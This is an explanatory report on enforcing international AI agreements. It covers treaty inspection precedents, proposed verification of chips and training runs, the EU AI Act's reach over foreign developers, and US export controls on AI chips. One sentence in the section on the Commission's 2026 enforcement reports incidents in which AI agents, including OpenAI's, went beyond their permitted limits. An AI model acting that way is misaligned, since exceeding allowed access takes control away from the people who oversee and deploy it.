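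Even a cooperative government largely controls when inspectors arrive. The OPCW (2026) reports that it agreed with the Syrian authorities in 2025 to postpone a visit to a military base because Syria could not guarantee the team's security. The base held undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. The team visited in late January 2026, after Syria had supplied the information the OPCW needed to send it safely. Until then, the OPCW could only advise Syria to keep the items where they were.

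### How the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, regular visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed wording to a 218-page compromise. On 25 July that year the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support the text, "even with changes".

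Talks in Geneva on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) collapsed after the United States rejected it. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, quotes an official close to the negotiations who said that the United States was the only country at the session that did not support the protocol. But some of the other governments' support was conditional. They were still demanding concessions, including the end of separate export control groups, so the talks might have stalled even without the U.S. rejection.

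Commercial secrecy was one of several American objections to the draft protocol. Mahley argued that inspectors could work out a plant's capacity, and from that its market and likely profit, and could see the production layouts that made a firm efficient. The draft let companies hide such information, but he thought a company that hid a lot of it would look guilty, and that a competitor or hostile government could exploit the suspicion. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) also objected that visits would expose American research on defences against biological weapons.

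But the statement's main argument was that the inspections would not work. Almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons research, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would have visited only some of the sites on an incomplete list, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. In their summary, Wasil and colleagues attribute the American rejection to concerns about proprietary information, but their longer account attributes it to ineffective verification, which fits Mahley's words better. Mahley was concerned about trade secrets because he saw no security benefit that would justify the risk of losing them.

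Other American officials disagreed. Two weeks before the United States rejected the protocol, Mahley briefed a House subcommittee (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). At the same briefing, former ambassador James Leonard said that completing the protocol would serve American security despite its clear imperfections. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that the Clinton administration would have "embraced" the protocol, while Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed it would not have.

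Mahley contrasted biology with chemistry, where dangerous precursors come from a limited number of recognisable plants, so an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. Large AI training runs are currently more like chemistry because they need buildings full of specialised chips, but they will become more like biology if developers learn to spread them over many small sites. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for AI than it was for either industry, because someone who copies a model's weights has the product itself, whereas a visitor who sees a factory's layout only learns something useful about it.

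### What inspectors would check at an AI company

Two papers set out in detail what verification of an AI treaty might involve. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through peer review, draw on published research and 18 expert interviews. They would require companies to declare, in confidence, which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

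- The declared work took place as described.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- No large group of chips went undeclared.

The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, which leaves out ordinary businesses and most research.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with tracking chips. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, compare their identifiers with a register and install cameras to show whether anyone moves them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this could begin within a year. Chips that securely report their location are at least two years away. Newly made chips would be easier to track because fewer than 20 factories fabricate the most advanced ones. Export rules could also keep these chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments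 would have to cooperate.

Checking a training run is harder, because counting chips does not show what they were used for. A company could log its chips' work, and inspectors could rerun samples of that work in a data centre that both sides trust. Another method would limit the connections between small groups of chips, so that the chips could still run models for users but could not efficiently train a large model together. For safety tests, special hardware could confirm that the company later uses the same model that was tested, without revealing the model to the tester.

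Baker and colleagues group their methods into six layers, each of which might in principle verify compliance by itself. Applied to a private developer, the layers would make these demands:

| Layer | What the state must permit | What the company must reveal | What is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Foreign experts vetting chip designs, and random checks for tampering | Signed records of each large job, which software checks without showing the contents | Current chips are probably not secure enough, and replacing them could mean replacing millions |
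| Taps on the network between chips | Jointly vetted devices in data centres | A sample of the data that passes between chips | The strongest taps need redesigned hardware, and the analysis is unsolved |
| Power and other sensors, with sample jobs run again | Sensors on site and a data centre that both sides trust | Power use, plus enough code and data to repeat part of a job | Methods for inferring a job from its power use, and tests that expose false records |
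| Whistleblower programmes | Regular private contact between staff and inspectors, with legal protection | Some of its declarations, so that staff can compare them with what they know | Nothing technical, but success depends on the staff |
| Staff interviews | Foreign officials questioning residents | Answers on an agreed range of subjects | Nothing technical, but people may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence gathering by other states | No formal permission, though a treaty could forbid interference with some methods | Nothing voluntarily | Results are uncertain and hard to show to third parties |

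The methods that are ready now are mostly the most intrusive for a state and its companies. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so a government that wants a treaty soon would have to admit more people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates data-centre inspections as deployable today, but notes that they are labour-intensive and do not provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an earlier study's finding that the highest level of AI audit, which includes short-notice visits and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

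Better technology would mainly reduce how much information companies have to disclose. Ideally, a sealed computer would examine a model and show inspectors only whether it had passed. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. However, Baker and colleagues expect today's security features to be hackable. A test that satisfies a cooperative company and a friendly regulator also may not satisfy two hostile governments.

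Checking compliance through reports from staff requires no new hardware, and large projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Staff reports would become less effective if AI systems did more of the engineering, because fewer people would know what a company was doing.

None of these methods can show that a safety test is sound. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. An inspector may therefore be able to confirm that a company ran the required test on the right model, but experts may still disagree about what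 the result means.

Suppose State C suspects that Company X has used its data centre in State B for an untested run. X says that its chips spent the past 120 days answering customers' questions. Inspectors count 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, which is enough to cross the example agreement's threshold in that time. The count shows only that X could have broken the rule. To learn more, the inspectors need power records, sample jobs or interviews, which B must have agreed to allow. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right. C could then bring a claim against B for blocking the inspectors, without having to prove what X did first.

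### When the site belongs to a company

Scher and Thiergart assume that governments play a major role in AI development and that any cheating is done by a state willing to spend billions of dollars to hide it. But some checks are easier when a private company owns the site. A company has no intelligence service and cannot jail an employee for talking to an inspector. Its own government may also want to know what it is doing, and can order searches and require testimony under penalty of law. Methods that would not stop a determined state might therefore be enough to stop a company acting alone. Scher and Thiergart call for more research on domestic regulation and on less capable cheaters.

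Inspecting a private company raises problems that inspecting a state project would not. A government can agree to show inspectors its own secrets, but a company may go to court to protect its secrets, and its data centre may hold the data of thousands of customers. The company will also worry that an inspector from a country with a competing AI industry might pass on what they learn. If a developer rents its chips from a cloud provider, inspectors need both firms to cooperate, and each can blame the other for failing to do so.

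It is still difficult to tell whether a company deceived its government or had its help. Baker and colleagues would require cloud providers and host governments to report violations. Both should normally notice a violation before an international inspector does, so a failure to report it could suggest complicity. This is reasonable evidence against a government with capable inspectors, but weak evidence against one without them, because it may have missed the violation.

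### Why the chemical weapons organisation cannot demand test results

AI companies already test whether their models could help someone make a chemical weapon, but the OPCW has no right to see the results. In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, Sofi (2026) notes that the OPCW cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for review, disclose its internal attempts to misuse a model, or consult the OPCW before releasing a new one. Sofi compares the weapons specialists that Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring to a treaty body's verification officers, except that the specialists answer to a chief executive.

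The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW inspection rights only against states, and those rights cover chemicals and the places that make, store or use them, not AI models. The United States must forbid its companies to help anyone make a chemical weapon, but the convention does not require it to collect or share the results of AI safety tests. Members could add that duty by amending the convention, or any one of them could require its developers to send results to the OPCW. Until then, the OPCW can ask companies to cooperate, and any promise to admit outside evaluators remains voluntary.

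### Would a national inspector cost less sovereignty?

A common answer to objections about foreign inspectors is to let each state's own regulator inspect its companies while outsiders audit the regulator. Wasil and colleagues cite proposals for an international body that would certify national regulators. Aviation has had a similar system since the 1990s, in which the International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's aviation laws, staffing and safety oversight.

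Having international inspectors audit national regulators instead of companies would intrude less on state sovereignty. Foreign officials would work in a government office instead of a private data centre, company secrets would stay with the company's own government, and domestic law would settle questions about warrants. It would also require fewer international inspectors. The state would still have to open its files and accept criticism of its regulator, but many governments already do that for aviation.

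An audit can show that a regulator has qualified staff and sensible procedures without showing that its reports are true. A regulator that hid a violation on its government's orders could still pass a well-run audit. Nuclear safeguards address the same problem by letting the IAEA rely on each state's accounts of its nuclear material but also giving it the right to take its own measurements.

National inspection can address the fear that a company will deceive its government, but it does little about the fear that the government itself will cheat. Many countries could accept national inspection from one another. The United States and China distrust each other's governments as well as each other's companies, so they would need some independent checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have its own inspectors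 confirm that each country had moved its chips into declared facilities. For smaller data centres, the treaty body would coordinate oversight of each government's own efforts.

The work could also be divided by sensitivity, with foreign inspectors counting chips and reading power meters, which reveals fairly little about a company's technology, and the national regulator examining models and code. To make the regulator's reports harder to falsify, foreign inspectors could choose at random which of its inspections to attend. The United States and China would still have to admit each other's officials to private data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union once did at the factory gates in Utah and Votkinsk.

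## How far one country's law can reach companies abroad

Under the *Lotus* judgment, a state can pass laws about what happens inside a foreign data centre even if it cannot inspect it. A state dissatisfied with how others supervise AI developers can therefore regulate foreign companies without a treaty, and enforce its rules through what those companies own or want to sell within its borders. The European Union's AI Act is the largest attempt at this.

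### Three grounds for making rules

States mostly justify the reach of their laws on three grounds. The first is territory, which covers conduct inside the state, including conduct that starts abroad and finishes inside the state. The second is nationality, which covers a state's citizens and companies wherever they act. The United States uses it to punish American firms that bribe officials in other countries. The third is effects, which covers what foreigners do abroad if it has substantial consequences inside the state.

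Governments have disagreed most over whether a country's law can cover conduct abroad because of its effects at home. In 1945 an American appeals court applied US competition law to a Canadian aluminium company that had agreed with European producers to limit output, because the agreement was meant to affect American imports. Britain objected to this approach for decades, and in 1980 it passed a law that lets ministers forbid British firms to comply with foreign orders of this kind. The EU later moved closer to the American view. In 2017, in a case about the chipmaker Intel, its Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can cover conduct abroad with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the Union.

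AI services easily meet a test of this kind, since a model trained in Iowa can answer users in Berlin. It can also answer users in a hundred other countries, each with the same claim to regulate it, and no general rule of international law ranks these claims. Courts sometimes voluntarily limit the reach of their own country's law out of respect for other states.

### Why officers stop at the border

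In 2000 the FBI invited two Russian hackers to Seattle for a fake job interview, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from servers in Russia. American judges accepted the evidence, but in 2002 Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents. A regulator that logged into a foreign developer's computers from its own offices without permission could expect a similar response.

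A state can avoid this problem by giving orders to someone within its reach. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft resisted, and in 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed a law requiring American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they keep it. So the United States could order an American developer to produce training records from a data centre abroad. A country where the developer only has users has far fewer ways to enforce such an order.

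Governments ordinarily get evidence from abroad through mutual legal assistance. Prosecutors in one country send a request to a central office in another, which checks it against local law and, if necessary, asks a local court for an order. Local police then collect the evidence. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A developer can release several models in that time. Mutual legal assistance treaties also mainly cover criminal cases, and skipping a safety test is not a crime in most countries.

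Collecting a penalty abroad is harder still. Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1825 that "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," and courts in most countries still follow that rule for fines owed to foreign governments. A regulator in Brussels, for example, could not normally get a Californian court to collect a fine.

### A company in several states at once

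When a developer operates in several countries, what each state can do depends on which part of the company it has.

| What is in the state | Main ground for making rules | What officers can do there |
|---|---|---|
| The company's incorporation | Nationality | Order the company to act, and in an extreme case dissolve it |
| Headquarters | Territory | Search offices, question managers, freeze bank accounts |
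| A subsidiary | Territory and nationality, for the subsidiary | Fine it and seize its assets |
| A data centre | Territory | Inspect it or switch it off |
| Some staff | Territory | Question them, and prosecute them for their own offences |
| Users only | Effects, and territory for the sale | Block the service or payments for it |

A company can choose where to incorporate, but its engineers and chips are harder to move, which limits how far it can escape a country's law by incorporating elsewhere. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Despite the move, China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal within weeks.

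Subsidiaries cause a different problem, because most countries treat a parent company and its subsidiary as separate legal persons, so one does not automatically owe the other's debts. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court refused to let California courts hear claims against the German carmaker over its Argentine subsidiary's conduct merely because another subsidiary sold its cars in California. An AI developer could use the same principle to keep its model, its revenue and its European sales office in three separate companies. A regulator can respond by writing its law to cover the whole corporate group. One law firm reads the EU's rules on fines for AI models this way.

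### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's scope clause, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever that provider has its offices. General-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The Act also covers foreign companies that supply or use AI systems if people in the Union use the output. Without this rule on output, a European firm could escape the Act by sending its data to a contractor abroad and having an AI system process it there.

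According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model reaches the market when it first becomes available in the Union, whether through a download, a cloud service, an API or an app. This guidance does not bind courts, but it describes how the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act. Providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training material and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose "systemic risk". Providers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

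Article 54 of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the Union before it puts a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If it thinks the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the Commission why. European officials therefore have an address and documents within their reach, but Article 54 does not make the representative pay the provider's fines.

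### How the Commission can enforce it

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and request changes. Under *Article 93* (European Commission edition), it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

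*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask an AI provider for access to a model's source code and weights, the computers that host it, and everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also tell the provider to turn off logs that would record the evaluation. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if the evidence at first sight shows a breach and a risk of serious damage.

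The company itself opens its systems to the Commission, so no European officer has to enter the United States. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it in Europe. Refusing may not break any law in the company's home state, so the pressure to comply has to come from what it could lose in the EU.

The European Commission's edition of *Article 101* limits the fine to 3 percent of a provider's total worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for providers with turnover above €500 million. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion. This assumes that the whole group's revenue counts, as Freshfields' *Understanding fines under the AI Act* interprets the rule. If only the revenue of the company that formally provides the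 model counted, a group could reduce its maximum fine by giving that role to a small subsidiary.

Actual fines would probably be much lower. The Commission must keep them proportionate and give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That was about 0.25 percent of Alphabet's yearly revenue, while the Act allows up to 10 percent for a first offence. Still, Google changed its search results in Europe in September so that they no longer favoured its other services.

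### What the Commission had done by late 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it sent AI companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the Union and who has seen the process from their side, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

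The requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission has not published their names. One set asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training material nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", but a company that ignores a request made under the Act's information powers, or answers it falsely, can be fined.

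In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that providers put their affairs in order. etailment, citing the technology site Heise, links the requests to incidents in which AI agents, including OpenAI's, went beyond their permitted limits. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, so it doesn't have to rely only on what companies tell it. To help find violations, it has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints from businesses that build on general-purpose models. Engineers in San Francisco can use the whistleblower channel without European officials having to travel there.

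But answering a letter is a small burden for a company. An order to withdraw a popular American model would be a much harder test, and accounts of the Commission's work up to early December 2026 mention no such order.

### What gives the law force, and where it runs out

Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed more than €90 million in fines and penalties on it for breaking EU privacy law. The regulators had the legal authority to fine Clearview, but the company had no office in the EU and no assets in Europe for them to seize. Clearview argued that European law did not apply to it and called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". The Dutch regulator said that earlier fines had not changed the company's behaviour and began looking into whether it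 could hold the directors personally responsible.

Most frontier developers are less able to resist than Clearview. Google has offices, thousands of staff and several data centres in the Union, and OpenAI and Anthropic have subsidiaries in Ireland. A company without property in the Union may still comply to keep its customers there. In March 2023, when OpenAI had no European office, Italy's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then added age checks and clearer privacy information, and the service returned about four weeks later.

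Sometimes a company follows EU rules everywhere because separate versions would cost more, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer has good reason to run one safety process for the whole world. But it can easily offer the finished model in some countries and not others. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its next models that could handle images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. A company that withholds a model loses European sales, but European users also lose access to the model, so a regulator has to weigh their loss before it makes demands.

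The Act does not cover training a model that is never sold in Europe. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model in the European Commission's edition of *Article 3* leaves out models used only for those purposes. A provider planning a European release must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Its other duties before release are less clear. The Commission had promised guidance on the development phase, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, found no significant explanation in the final text. The EU could have tried to write a wider law based on effects, but it chose to leave research free, so this limit is political rather than legal.

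Suppose Company X trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in State B without the outside test that the example agreement requires, and neither A nor B responds. State C, where X has only customers, bans the sale of untested models and sets fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. X's turnover is €40 billion a year, €1 billion of it in C. C can block the model and fine X up to €1.2 billion, which is more than a year of X's sales there. X might prefer to leave C, which could then seize any money that its residents still owe X, but a court in A would probably refuse to collect the rest. If X never offers the model in C, the law does not apply. Even when it does, C acts only after the run has finished, although the agreement was meant to stop the run from starting.

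### How home states push back

A company's home state can object even to foreign regulation that international law permits. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum, "Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties", in which he threatened tariffs and other measures against governments that imposed discriminatory taxes, fines or rules on American firms. An accompanying White House fact sheet named the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, the latter of which covers online content.

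In a joint trade statement that August, the EU and the United States committed to addressing "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the Commission maintained that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and listed possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner in charge of much of the EU's digital legislation.

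The Supreme Court weakened one of these threats in February 2026, when it ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency-powers law the president had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise them. He can still impose tariffs in response to foreign rules under trade laws that require an investigation first. Also in February 2026, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report accusing the Commission of using the Digital Services Act to censor Americans.

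These disputes were mostly about competition and online speech rather than AI models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), enforcement of the Act will probably add to the strain. Retaliation does not make the AI Act unlawful, but it makes the Act harder for the EU to use, because industries such as cars or steel might suffer. A group of countries that set the same conditions would be harder to single out for retaliation.

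Some countries forbid their companies to cooperate with foreign regulators or refuse to enforce foreign rulings. Since 2010, American courts have had to reject foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for speech, and Congress could pass a similar law for AI penalties. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is plausible but unsettled that this covers requests from the European Commission. If it does, a Chinese developer could be penalised in Europe for withholding its training records and in China for sending them.

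### Open weights

All these methods work best when a developer keeps its model on its own servers. Then it can cut off users, change the model or switch it off. Some companies instead publish the model weights, and anyone with suitable computers can run the model. That weakens each ground of jurisdiction:

- Territory: copies can run in any country, and the developer needs no office or server where people use them.
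- Nationality: the home state can punish the developer, but a foreigner who downloaded the weights is not its national.
- Effects: the harm still occurs in the regulating state, but a stranger may have caused it with a copy that he altered, which makes the developer's responsibility much harder to establish.

A regulator's ability to enforce the law is more limited than its legal authority. It can order a developer to withdraw its model and can remove the model from websites within its reach, but it cannot find every copy on private computers.

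Chinese developers have made enforcing national law against companies abroad a practical problem. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek's model weights stayed available for download, including from American websites, and an Italian company could run them without sending DeepSeek any data.

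Governments elsewhere use these models. AI Singapore, a national programme, built a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, says Chinese open models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, beyond the reach of any system that governs only Western developers. The column gives no usage figures, but researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one person may download a model many times and never use it.

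The AI Act tries to attach duties to whoever brings an open model into the EU. If the developer has explicitly excluded use there, the company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes its provider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Regulators can fine that company because it sells in Europe, but it did not train the model and may be unable to document how it was trained. If the developer has not excluded EU use, it remains responsible, but that helps the Commission only if it has some leverage over the developer.

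The rules for people who modify models leave another gap. The Commission says a modifier normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute, which is over 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with 10^25. Removing a model's safety training usually takes a tiny fraction of this, so somebody could remove the safeguards and publish the result without taking on a provider's duties. Criminal law might still apply to what people then do with it.

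Providers of open models below the systemic-risk threshold can also skip the European representative and much of the documentation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, with roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. Newer Chinese models may exceed it, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. In either case, the provider must comply in full even if the model's weights are public. But if the developer had no European office or revenue, the Commission would be in much the same position as the regulators that fined Clearview.

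## Control of chips and computing power as a substitute for treaty enforcement

A government that cannot collect a fine from a foreign developer may still be able to deny it the chips it needs. A company can keep its money and managers outside a regulator's jurisdiction, but a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make. Governments with authority over those firms can block sales before the chips leave the factory. The United States has done this since 2022, without a treaty, mainly to hold back China.

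### A supply chain with few suppliers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compared AI chips with nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, controls goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
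|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others | Mostly the United States |
| Machines that print the finest circuits (extreme ultraviolet lithography) | ASML only | Netherlands |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss only | Germany |
| Fabricating the most advanced chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
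| Refining rare earths | Mostly Chinese firms, with about 90 percent of output | China |

One industry study put Taiwan's share of capacity for the most advanced chips at 92 percent in 2019. TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona, so the share is probably somewhat lower now. ASML's machines would be very difficult to smuggle, since each fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to a column in Mint.

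International law rarely obliges a state to sell goods to another. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary ban on intervention, although it did breach a friendship treaty between the two countries. Trade agreements limit export controls more seriously. In December 2022 China complained about the American chip controls to the World Trade Organization, whose rules restrict export bans but make an exception for national security.

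### The licence and the end-user check

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American export control system. A company may need a licence to export a chip from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to a new user or use within a foreign country. According to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*, the requirement depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. A chip that needs no licence for an ordinary buyer may therefore need one for a military buyer in the same country.

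The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips for China in October 2022. A year later it extended licence requirements to more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because Chinese buyers were using third countries to get round the first controls, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Since November 2023 the requirement has also depended on where a buyer is headquartered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS has confirmed the requirement covers Chinese companies operating in other countries, so a Chinese firm's data centre in Germany needs an American licence for its chips.

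BIS sends officers abroad to check that buyers have kept their promises about where licensed goods go. These end-use checks need the host government's permission, like any other inspection on foreign soil, and for years China often delayed them. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on a list of unverified buyers. After 60 more days, it could move the company to the Entity List, which generally cuts a firm off from American technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* notes this change alongside the new chip rules. China then allowed more checks, and that December BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the unverified list. China kept its legal right to refuse entry, but refusing now put its companies at risk of losing access to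 American technology.

### Foreign goods under American rules

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so controls that covered only exports from the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule places a chip made abroad under American law if the manufacturer used certain American software, technology or equipment and the chip is going to a restricted destination or user. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

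The American claim to control these sales is legally bold because the manufacturer and buyer may both be foreign and the sale may take place entirely abroad. The claim rests on the use of American technology to make the product. In 1982 the United States tried to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline with similar controls, which it extended to American firms' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology. A court in The Hague found no basis in international law for applying them to Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, and ordered it to deliver its equipment. The United States dropped the controls that November.

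Companies now comply because they need American technology to make their next product. After Washington aimed the rule at Huawei in May 2020, TSMC stopped taking orders from the Chinese firm, previously one of its largest customers. The United States did not have to send officers into Taiwanese factories to enforce the rule. Other governments have noticed that this works. In October 2025, China announced a similar rule, under which some goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value.

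### Conditions attached to a sale

The seller's government can also demand promises in return for chips. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that had done business with Huawei. Under an agreement negotiated with the American and Emirati governments, the two companies gave binding assurances about security and responsible use, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. A foreign company that accepts such terms owes duties to the American government even if no law in its own country imposes them.

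In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for exports of certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip. The volume sold to China may not exceed half of what American customers buy. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), buyers must screen their own customers so that prohibited parties do not get remote access. BIS could also have required safety testing of the models trained on these chips, but it chose conditions that protect American supply and security.

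### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could rent one abroad, for example by having its engineers log in to a data centre in Malaysia. BIS had told companies that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

On 16 November BIS released a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. Under its main threshold, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's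 measure of a chip's computing power. The threshold equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At about 10^15 operations a second each, 750 chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore affects Chinese customers that use far less computing power than they would need to train a frontier model.

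Several provisions stretch ordinary export law:

- Chips that are already abroad can become subject to a licence requirement if the data centre starts serving restricted customers. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, although the chip stays in its rack.
- The operator is liable even if it had no part in importing the chips, and American operators get no exemption. Those already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
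- Separate sites count together if they share resources or workloads. The rule also covers a permitted customer that trains models for a restricted company, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.
- If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

The last provision avoids the ban on enforcing law abroad. American officers cannot demand a Malaysian data centre's customer list in Malaysia, but Nvidia's distributors can refuse to sell to an operator that will not share it. The rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", such as an online shop's product suggestions, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

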